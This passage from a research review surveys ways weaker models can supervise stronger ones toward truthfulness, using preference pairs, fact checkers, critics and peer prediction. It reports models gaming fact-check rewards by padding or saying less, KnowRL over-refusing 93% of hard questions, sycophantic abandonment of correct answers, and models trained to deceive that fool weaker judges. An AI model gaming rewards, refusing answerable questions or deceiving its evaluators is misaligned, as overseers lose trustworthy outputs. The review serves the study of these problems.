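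Fabricated falsehoods also worked better on MedHallu than ordinary failed answers, by 4 or 7 points depending on which of two published scores for the same model is right. But the students learned to spot falsehoods, which doesn't show that they would write fewer of them. Pandit and colleagues don't name the models that wrote the falsehoods, but those models were probably not weaker than the students, because the students were so small.

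### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

The weak authors in Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, were clearly weaker than the student. Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B each wrote solutions to maths problems for Llama2-70B, which had no access to the correct answers. The student first trained on solutions whose final answers agreed with its own. The researchers then built preference pairs as follows:

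1. The student solved each problem several times. If its most common answer reached a threshold, such as 60% of attempts, that answer counted as correct. Otherwise they dropped the problem.
2. If the weak model's answer was different, its solution became the rejected one, and a student solution with the common answer became the chosen one.
3. If the weak model's answer was the same, its solution became the chosen one, and a student solution with a less common answer became the rejected one.

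In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15. The chosen answer, 25, came from the student's solutions.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. ORPO is a variant of DPO that also trains the student to imitate the chosen answer.

| Weak author | Weak author's accuracy | Student before the pairs | Student after DPO | Student after ORPO |
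|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 25.2% | 56.0% | 64.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.8% | 62.6% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

The weak models' mistakes provided a training signal that the student's own answers couldn't. After DPO, the student's accuracy was 62.4% when it wrote both answers in each pair, compared with 66.2% when Llama2-7B contributed. Yang and colleagues explain that pairs written entirely by the student only rank its common answers above its rare ones, an order it already follows.

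The method worked less well on problems the student could rarely solve. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student started at about 14% accuracy. DPO lowered that by 1.4 to 2.6 points, while ORPO raised it by 1.0 to 2.2. In a newer pairing, Llama3-8B-Instruct supervised Llama3-70B on very difficult problems from OlympicArena. The student reached 15.7%, compared with 12.5% after only imitating the weaker model's solutions, a difference of about ten questions.

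These experiments measured correctness, which is closer to truth than a helpfulness score is. However, the student judged which answers were correct, so if it has learned a popular misconception, it can reject a true answer from the weaker model.

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work the other way round. Three weak teachers with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers for the student, Llama2-70B, which kept whichever of the three it assigned the highest probability. The rejected answers came from a copy of the student that the researchers had trained to behave badly. The teachers also learned from the student's good answers, and the exchange ran for three rounds.

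The student's average score rose from 49.4 after SFT on weak answers to 67.9 after the third round. Scores were substantially lower when Lyu and colleagues used the weak teachers' bad answers instead of the student's own. They argue that training should penalise bad behaviour that the student is already prone to. The scores came from a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't show whether the student became more truthful.

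The two studies are compatible if what matters is whether the student might make the mistake itself. A 70B model that fails a third of the GSM8K problems may well overlook the word "twice", while a small model's rude or clumsy reply may be unlike anything the larger model would write. This explanation is tentative because neither study measured how closely the weaker models' errors resembled the student's.

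### When the preferred answer is the false one

Existing preference data contains falsehoods that nobody set out to write, and some of them are in the chosen answers. Factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), the method that Chaduvula and colleagues propose, gives every answer a label of 0 if it is factual and 1 if it isn't. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, the method swaps them. It also changes the loss:

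$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big)$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 when a true answer is paired with a false one and 0 when both have the same label. The penalty $\lambda$ means the student must widen the gap between the true and false answers further before the loss becomes small. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gap is 50, the gradient of ordinary DPO with respect to the gap is less than 1% of its maximum, while that of F-DPO with $\lambda = 100$, the paper's main setting, is still at 99%.

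Of the 45,000 training pairs, 20,000 contained a true answer and a false one. To get enough false answers, the researchers had a language model, which they don't name, rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while keeping them fluent and confident. GPT-4o-mini supplied all the binary factuality labels. The researchers told it to label vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers non-factual, as well as false ones.

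The share of responses with noticeable factual errors fell from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 7.2% to 0.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. It rose for one of the seven models, Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%. Swapping the mislabelled pairs helped even without the new loss. Ordinary DPO made Qwen2-7B less factual, but with swapped pairs its error rate was 17.6%, slightly lower than before training.

GPT-4o-mini also judged these results, so the students may partly have learned its preferences. On AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, it found few errors before training and little change afterwards. The error rate went from 0.9% to 0.8% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.7% to 3.0% in Qwen3-8B. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions are better evidence because they don't depend on this judge. Qwen2.5-14B's score on them rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. However,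 a student trained to reject confident fabrications may also favour the guarded style common among the benchmark's true answers.

GPT-4o-mini was probably more capable than most of these students, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weaker labeller would do. If a weaker labeller marked an unfamiliar true statement as false, the method could swap the answers in a correct pair, making it incorrect, and the penalty would then increase that pair's effect on training.

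### Reading instead of remembering

Tian and colleagues established the basic method for training on fact checks in 2023. They sampled several answers from a model, scored them with an automatic fact checker, and used the scores to form preference pairs for DPO. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues replaced the outside checker with the model's evaluation of its own answers. Most later methods that consult documents check each claim in an answer, as VeriScore does, and score the answer by its factual precision, the share of its claims that the documents support.

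*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) describes how to turn such scores into preference pairs. The student writes ten answers to each prompt, and the pair with the largest difference in precision goes into the training set. The difference must exceed 10 percentage points, and the lengths must be within about 10% of each other. Removing false claims shortens an answer, so without the length limit the chosen answer would usually be shorter and the student would learn to write less.

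Retrieval narrows the gap between small and large checkers, because neither has to rely on memory. But a small checker still has to recognise paraphrases, distinguish people with the same name and detect when a passage only seems to support the claim.

Two prominent methods from 2025 used checkers larger than their students. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to check a student with 8 billion parameters. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to check students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes smaller checkers, a claim extractor and a verifier with 14 billion parameters each, built to run fast enough for use during training.

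One experiment probably used a checker much smaller than its student. Amatya and colleagues reran FLAME with Llama-2-70B as the student and took the factuality scores from Inst-LLaMA, a fine-tuned version of an early open model. Ordinary DPO lowered the student's factual precision on biographies from 53.9% after ordinary SFT to 51.6%. FLAME, which also changes the SFT stage, reached 54.2%. The checker's scores may therefore have helped prevent the drop, but the student was hardly more factual than after ordinary SFT. Its answers were also less helpful, winning only 37.7% of comparisons against the ordinary DPO model.

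The quality of the evidence can matter as much as the checker. Two of the researchers in the same study labelled 300 claims by hand and compared their labels with those of VeriScore, the checking procedure. Where the researchers agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It treats a true claim with no supporting passage the same as a false one. A student trained on these verdicts may learn to leave out obscure truths. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered measured precision by about 20 points, a larger effect than any training method had.

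Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for contradictions instead of support, so an obscure truth passes unless a document conflicts with it. They also made the right documents easier to find by searching the web in advance, using an OpenAI model's answer to the same prompt. Without that search, a small checker might miss more errors.

### How fact checks can reward saying less

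An answer with a single correct claim has perfect precision, while one with 40 correct claims out of 50 scores only 80%. A student trained on precision alone can therefore improve its score by saying less. It can also improve its score by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model in an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

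They designed a reward that also values detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

$T$ is the number of claims, and $F$ is the number of those claims that have support. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$ for illustration, and assumes that only the second answer is preferred to the original model's.

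| Answer | Precision alone | Precision and detail | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct claim | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 40 correct claims out of 50, on topic | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.66 |
| 50 correct claims, off topic | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Precision alone gives the useful answer the lowest score. Adding the detail term ranks the off-topic answer first, and the useful answer comes first only when the relevance term is included. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) likewise describes the extra terms as protection against degenerate solutions such as overly short responses. But these terms depend on a model's judgement of quality, which brings back the preferences that fact checking was meant to avoid.

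Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that training with this reward raised precision by an average of 23.1 points across six datasets and the number of correct claims per answer by 23%. Amatya and colleagues, who had the resources for only about a tenth as much training, saw precision on biographies rise by 1.1 points and the number of correct claims fall.

Another option is an all-or-nothing reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues score an answer 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This denies the student partial credit for padding, but it might favour short answers even more strongly. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 50 claims only 36%. A vague answer is even more likely to pass, since hardly any document will contradict it.

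In practice, the penalty for drifting from the original model seems to have limited this effect. In the paper's main comparison, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the number of correct claims barely changed. The share of incorrect claims was 66.9% with DPO on fact-checked pairs and 51.7% with a reward based on VeriScore. The student's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. The researchers also stopped training early if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the reward alone may not explain the good result.

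On short questions, a student can improve its measured accuracy by refusing to answer. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, rewards reasoning that the checker can support and also gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the student is right with probability $p$, the average reward for answering is $3p - 1$, so refusing gives a higher reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds. On 500 difficult questions, the released KnowRL model declined 93% of the time, compared with 10% for its starting model. Its accuracy, calculated only on the questions it answered, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

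Fact-checked training doesn't always reduce detail. Amatya and colleagues also tested the released model of FactAlign, a method that trains a model on answers and sentences that a checker has marked good or bad. The released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model with the method themselves, it became less factual, although they left out the general training data used in the original recipe.

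### When training suppresses truth or encourages invention

Even a correctly labelled pair can do harm, because DPO may make both answers less likely. Noam Razin and colleagues named this effect *likelihood displacement* in 2024. The risk may be greater when the two answers are very similar, because making one less likely can affect the other. This is a possible drawback of using false answers that differ from the true ones in a single detail.

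In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) took the true answers to factual questions from a database and had the student generate its own most probable false answers. The models had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table shows their accuracy on PopQA.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
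| Imitating true statements alone | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both together | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made all three models less accurate, even though every chosen answer was true and every rejected one was an error the student was likely to make. On a second set of facts, from Wikidata, DPO alone raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's first answers from 20.7% to 33.8%, but the share of questions for which the truth appeared anywhere among its most probable answers fell from 67.0% to 47.5%. Both changes would be expected if DPO had suppressed some truths along with the falsehoods.

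The usual remedy is to add an SFT term that rewards the student for keeping the chosen answer probable. In the Canberra example at the start of the report, DPO's loss was 0.474 whether the true answer became more or less likely. Adding the term with a weight of 0.1 changes the loss to 0.274 when the true answer becomes more likely and 0.574 when it becomes less likely, so training now favours making it more likely. MACPO and ORPO both include such a term, which may explain why ORPO improved the student on MATH while DPO made it worse.

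However, training the student to imitate chosen answers that state facts outside its knowledge may make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues raised this concern in 2024, and Chen, Asai and colleagues cite later work that also links fine-tuning on such facts to more hallucination. To prevent this, FLAME uses the student's own answers as SFT targets. In the original experiments, this raised factual precision on biographies after SFT from 44.7% to 49.5%. In the rerun by Amatya and colleagues, precision rose only from 53.9% to 54.6%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

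The risk is greater when a weak author writes the chosen answers. If those answers contain a claim that a more knowledgeable student doesn't recognise, the claim is more likely to be an error than a fact the student hasn't learned. An SFT term would then train the student to repeat the claim. It is safer to take the chosen answer from the student itself or a reliable source, and have the weak author write only the false answer.

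## Can a weaker model's critiques improve a stronger model?

Critique is another way to keep the chosen answer in the stronger model's own words. The weaker model points out a flaw, the stronger model revises its answer, and the developer pairs the revision with the original. The weaker model doesn't have to write a correct answer itself, but it does have to identify real flaws.

### How a critique becomes a training pair

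The table shows two answers at each step of the procedure. Both are about Australia's parliament, which met in Melbourne from 1901 until it moved to Canberra in 1927.

| Step | The critic is right | The critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student's answer | "Parliament has met in Canberra since 1901." | "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927." |
| Critique | "Parliament first met in another city." | "Parliament has always met in Canberra." |
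| Student's revision | "Parliament met in Melbourne until 1927, then moved to Canberra." | "Parliament has met in Canberra since 1901." |
| Training pair | Truth preferred to falsehood | Falsehood preferred to truth |

In the first case, the critic didn't need to know about Melbourne or 1927, because the student supplied both. In the second, the student gave up a correct answer because the critic objected, a behavior researchers call sycophantic agreement. Training on that pair would make the false answer more likely even when nobody objects.

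*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes successful corrections from false reversals, in which mistaken criticism breaks something that was right. It measures both, because a model could avoid every false reversal by ignoring all feedback. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the student corrects after a critique, and $b$ the share of right answers that it reverses. Accuracy then changes by:

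$$(1-a)\,c - a\,b$$

Suppose the student corrects half of its wrong answers and reverses a tenth of its right ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, it gains 20 points. If it starts at 90%, it loses 4 points, and the false version is labeled as better in 64% of the pairs where exactly one version is true. A critic that helps a mediocre student can therefore harm a good one. To discard the bad revisions, the developer would need a way to tell which version is true.

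### Is it easier to find a flaw than to avoid one?

The case for weak critics rests on the assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-3-style models. They trained each model on human demonstrations to summarise passages, judge whether a summary had flaws and write critiques.

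The researchers compared generation, judging and critiquing by the quality of the summaries each skill could produce. For generation, they used the average quality of a single summary. For judging, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, it also wrote two, but the choice depended on how severe people found the flaws it named in its critiques.

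Both ways of choosing generally picked better-than-average summaries, so the models could recognise some flaws that they had failed to avoid. But judging worked better than critiquing on summaries, and the gap did not shrink as the models grew. The models could apparently tell that some summaries were poor without being able to name the problem. Judging also worked better on logic puzzles, while critiquing worked better on addition and reading comprehension. These mixed results complicate the argument in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that critique demands less of a weak model than labelling. Unlike a critic, a labeller can use knowledge that it can't put into words.

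The critics in this study were as capable as the models they criticised. Results for other pairings are less encouraging for a weak critic, because larger models wrote better critiques but their summaries were also harder to criticise. These results all rely on human judgements, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

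Newer studies confirm that larger models are better critics but suggest that training can make up for much of the difference. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that small, general-purpose models were poor at judging mathematical solutions and that larger ones were better. Training a 7B model on 4,500 carefully written critiques raised its F1 score from 34.1 to 54.1. After further reinforcement learning, the best version beat GPT-4o on five of six test sets. *RealCritic* (2025) scored critiques by the corrections they led to, and found that only o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, improved its answers by criticising itself.

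### CriticGPT and the cost of catching more errors

OpenAI's CriticGPT, the best-known model critic, started from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint as the ChatGPT model whose code it reviewed, so it was not the weaker model (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It was meant to help people judge that code. In a similar baseline from Anthropic's automated search, Wen and colleagues trained the strong student to write critiques that helped its weak teacher.

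To train CriticGPT, contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. A reward model learned these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also caught more of the hidden bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

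It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The two tendencies are connected, since a critique that makes more claims is more likely both to include the real bug and to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

$$\text{reward model's score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

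Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.4 and criticises five. The shorter critique ranks higher with $k = 0.1$, by 1.2 to 0.9, but the longer one ranks higher with $k = 0.3$, by 1.9 to 1.6. Raising $k$ therefore finds more real bugs but also produces more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught a similar number of bugs to the model alone, with fewer invented ones.

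The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted false objections.

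McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance between missed and invented errors would produce the best training data, and they did not train a model on the improved ratings. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own into the labels, the kind of error a student model is most likely to copy. They also suggest a single critique may be weaker than a debate, in which models answer each other's arguments.

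### Training a critic by what the revision achieves

A critic can also learn directly from whether its critiques lead to better answers. *RL4F*, an early example from 2023, kept GPT-3 fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a separate critic to guide its revisions. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to programming with a 32-billion-parameter critic, Qwen2.5-Coder. The training had two stages:

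1. The critic saw the results of running each program, such as an error message, and wrote a critique based on them. It then learned to write such critiques without seeing the results.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and a second copy of the original model revised the program after each one. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training favoured the critiques that did better than the others in their group.

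They then paired the critic with GPT-4o, which they did not train. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-4o solved 20.6% by itself, compared with 7.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder. All figures in the table are percentages of all problems.

| Critic for GPT-4o | Wrong programs corrected | Right programs broken | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.9 | 21.0 |
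| Qwen before training | 3.5 | 3.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen after training | 5.0 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen before training, five rounds | 5.2 | 6.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen after training, five rounds | 7.9 | 3.0 | 25.5 |

The untrained critic did harm because it led GPT-4o to break nearly a fifth of the programs that had been right, and repeating the process made matters worse. It also led GPT-4o to correct more programs than GPT-4o's own critiques did. After training, the critic led GPT-4o to correct even more programs and break fewer. This is good evidence that a model can help another that is clearly better at the task.

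The advantage appeared mostly on these difficult problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o solved 32.3% alone, 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one. On a set of basic problems, GPT-4o solved 77.7% alone, and the trained critic added 0.2 points.

The same researchers tested untrained Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters as writers and critics, giving the critics the results of running the code. They conclude that critics less capable than the writer usually reduce its score. But of their three combinations with a smaller critic, the score fell by 9% in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 30% in the third, compared with the writer's score without a critic.

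For factual questions, the main obstacle is finding a reward for training the critic. Developers can run tests to check whether a program works, but most factual claims have no check that is as easy and reliable. A critic trained on another model's verdicts would learn that model's errors. *Critique-RL* (2025) also trains the critic on two separate tasks, telling right answers from wrong ones and giving useful feedback.

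### A small model that writes the correction

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a small model that reads a question and a larger model's answer, then writes a corrected version without a written critique, copying whatever needs no change. They built correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to the answers of 11 models. The table shows how the corrections changed TruthfulQA reliability scores for six of those models.

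| Model that wrote the answers | 2B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.7% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Claude 2 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +0.5% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.3% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +1.2% | +1.7% | +1.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | +10.0% | +11.8% | +16.9% |

A corrector with 2 billion parameters improved the answers of Llama2-70B-Chat, a model 35 times its size. But the correctors had been trained on revisions by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and people, so they had already received strong supervision. All three correctors made the answers of GPT-4, the most capable of the 11 models, slightly less reliable. This may be because GPT-4's answers contained few errors to fix and many correct statements that a corrector could make wrong.

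The researchers also paired each corrected answer with the original and used the pairs to train the model that had written the originals. Over three rounds, this made Alpaca2-7B safer and more helpful, whereas ordinary preference training made it only more helpful. They did not measure truthfulness or train a larger student in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a small corrector can write data that makes a strong model more truthful.

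### Critiques of factual claims

*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most complete test on facts. Its critic, FenCE, judged claims against documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and a knowledge graph. The critic was about the same size as its students, with 8 billion parameters to their 7 and 8 billion.

A larger model, Llama3-70B-chat, first split each of the student's answers into claims. FenCE then explained whether the documents supported each claim. For an unsupported claim, the researchers asked the student, without showing it any documents, whether the claim was true, false or unknown. If the student answered "unknown", it deleted the claim. Otherwise, it corrected the claim using the critique. As in FLAME, this was meant to avoid training the student on facts it hadn't already learned. Finally, FenCE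 scored the original and revised answers by factual precision, and these scores determined the preference pairs.

The table compares ways of using the same critic to train Llama3-8B-chat to write biographies.

| Training | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| SFT on the highest-scoring answers | 56.3% |
| Pairs of original and corrected answers | 58.9% |
| Pairs ranked by score, without corrections | 60.9% |
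| Pairs ranked by score, with corrections | 64.4% |
| The same, but deleting claims the student didn't know | 65.4% |

Most of the gain came from scoring the answers, and corrections based on the critiques added another 3.5 points. The last step added 1 point, a small gain on a test of 100 biographies. With the full method, the average number of correct claims rose from 17.8 to 20.4 while errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8, so the improvement did not come from the student saying less. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 58.9% to 67.1%.

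The procedure does not require the critic to be as large as the student. On a benchmark for checking claims against documents, FenCE had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for Llama3-70B-chat and 75.3% for GPT-4. An 8B critic with good documents might therefore help a much larger student, but the researchers did not test this. Part of FenCE's skill came from Llama3-70B-chat, which wrote the critiques it was trained on.

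Even simpler critics may be enough for some purposes. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025) uses lightweight models to comment on individual elements of a reply. It reports text comparable in quality to what a large model produces by revising its own work, while using much less compute, though well-written text can still be false.

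### The critique or the second attempt?

A student might improve just because it gets another try. Saunders and colleagues controlled for this by having models revise their summaries both with and without a critique. Revisions with a critique were better, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Generating eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best was a stronger baseline, and may have worked better than using critiques. Small models gained almost nothing from either kind of revision.

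*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* varied the quality of the critique instead. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On a single attempt, revising after a critique raised Phi-4's score from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The controls are easier to compare over sixteen attempts, with a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

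| Critique that Phi-4 received before revising | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A critique of the answer in question | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| A random critique from the same question | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| A critique that had spoiled a right answer, if there was one | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| A critique that had rescued a wrong answer, if there was one | 92.4% | 90.9% |

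On IFEval, even critiques selected because they had been harmful preserved about four-fifths of the gain, so most of it probably came from the chance to revise. A model may notice a missed requirement just by rereading the instructions. On the science questions, harmful critiques eliminated the gain, which suggests that a critique's content matters more when the answer depends on knowledge. The experiment did not test revision without a critique, so it can't completely separate the effect of revising from the effect of the critique's content.

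Two papers come closer to testing this. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), models revised mathematical solutions with and without first writing a critique. The critique helped in most settings, most clearly for a 1.5B model, which scored 58.0% on MATH500 with it and 55.6% without. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested revisions of answers with planted errors. Revisions guided by feedback made targeted corrections, while those without it mainly improved the style and sometimes left the error in place. This result bears more directly on truthfulness, because a student that doesn't detect a factual error won't remove it by trying again.

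A critique also tells the student that someone thinks it is wrong, which can have its own effect. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) separates this effect from that of the critique's content by comparing full critiques with a bare verdict on questions the model had failed four times in a row. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested whether challenges make models abandon correct answers. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers, while more compliant models abandoned none. Critiques of the reasoning caused no reversals in GPT-5.2 or GPT-4 Turbo, as long as they didn't also tell the model it had been wrong. With 20 answers per model, these rates are rough, but they suggest that critics should describe a possible flaw without saying the answer is wrong.

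Most of these experiments improved one answer at a time and left the student unchanged. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also trained students, without preference pairs. The student learned to give each word the probability it would have given had it seen the critique. With a 1.7B critic, a 4B student's accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. On IFEval, the 3.8B critic helped raise the 14B student from 61.6% to 68.7%.

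Training used only critiques that led to a correct revision, so the developer had to know the right answers. Those answers may account for much of the improvement. The paper does not report a comparison with a student trained the same way on correct revisions made without a critic.

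## Can a weak model reward honesty without knowing the answer?

Labellers, critics and fact checkers all have to judge whether something is right. Peer prediction avoids that requirement. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people, such as crowd workers, when nobody can check what they say. It rewards an answer for how much it helps predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models and uses a very small model to make the predictions.

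### How the score works

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. To score one of them, the *source*, the method takes another participant's answer as the *target*. A third model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer was, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns the difference:

$$\text{score} = \log \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target})$$

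Suppose the question is the capital of Australia and the target answered "Canberra". Without help, the expert gives that answer a probability of 0.25.

| Source's answer | Expert's new probability for "Canberra" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (honest) | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| "A city in Australia" (vague) | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Sydney" (deceptive) | 0.20 | −0.22 |

The expert never has to decide what the capital is. The vague answer earns nothing, so this score doesn't reward a student for saying less, whereas factual precision can.

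Each participant serves as both source and target, and its scores are summed over all the pairings. To make training data, Qiu and colleagues choose the highest-scoring answer to each question and reject the lowest-scoring one. The expert therefore labels the data, although it only makes predictions.

In practice, the expert reads a prompt that gives two students' answers to three earlier questions, then the answer of one student, Alice, to a new question. The researchers measure the probability that the expert assigns to the other student Bob's actual answer. The earlier questions matter because Alice's answer can be informative even when Bob disagrees with it. If Bob usually falls for trick questions, a correct answer from Alice may help the expert work out which mistake he will make. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help to predict a less informed target, but not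 the reverse.

### What the theory guarantees

Their first theorem extends a result that Schoenebeck and Yu proved for three agents. If all the other participants and the experts are honest, no participant can raise its expected score by lying, and no other stable arrangement gives anyone a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is.

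The proof uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Disguising an answer can remove some of that information but can't add any. For example, if a source says "Sydney" whether it believes the answer is Sydney or Canberra, its answer reveals less than an honest one would.

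The theorem is about honesty, not truth, so a participant that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia does best by saying so. It also doesn't rule out coordinated lying. If every participant swapped "true" and "false" and the expert knew it, their answers would be just as informative about each other and earn the same scores. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that a participant can't gain by lying alone.

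Real models also don't share the same beliefs. A second theorem allows them to differ within limits, as long as the participants and experts come from the same population and there are enough of both. With probability $1-\delta$, lying alone can then gain a participant at most $\epsilon$ if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

$$\frac{16K}{\epsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon}+\frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

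Here $N$ is the number of possible answers, and $K$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly two participants' answers can be related and one on how far the models' beliefs can differ. With both limits set to 1, four possible answers, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 284 participants and 284 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. The theorem is a good reason to prefer a large and varied pool, but it doesn't explain why a pool as small as the experiment's would work.

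### Repairing a model that had learned to deceive

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore that accuracy with DPO on 120,000 preference pairs. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one-sixtieth their size. The questions covered 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

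DPO on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. Pairs built by asking a model to judge the quality of each answer directly worked less well, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the size of the expert.

This is an impressive result for such a small model, but it shows that peer prediction can repair a damaged model, not that it can make an undamaged one more truthful. Qiu and colleagues report that the same training hardly affected ordinary models such as the original Llama. Three of the four copies that wrote the answers were honest versions of the student from before it was damaged, so the pairs probably taught the student to return to answers it already knew how to give.

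### Weak judges and deceptive models

The researchers also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive answers without any training. They instructed some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to give false but very convincing answers. These participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion.

Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, but a weaker one has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps more and misleading testimony does more damage.

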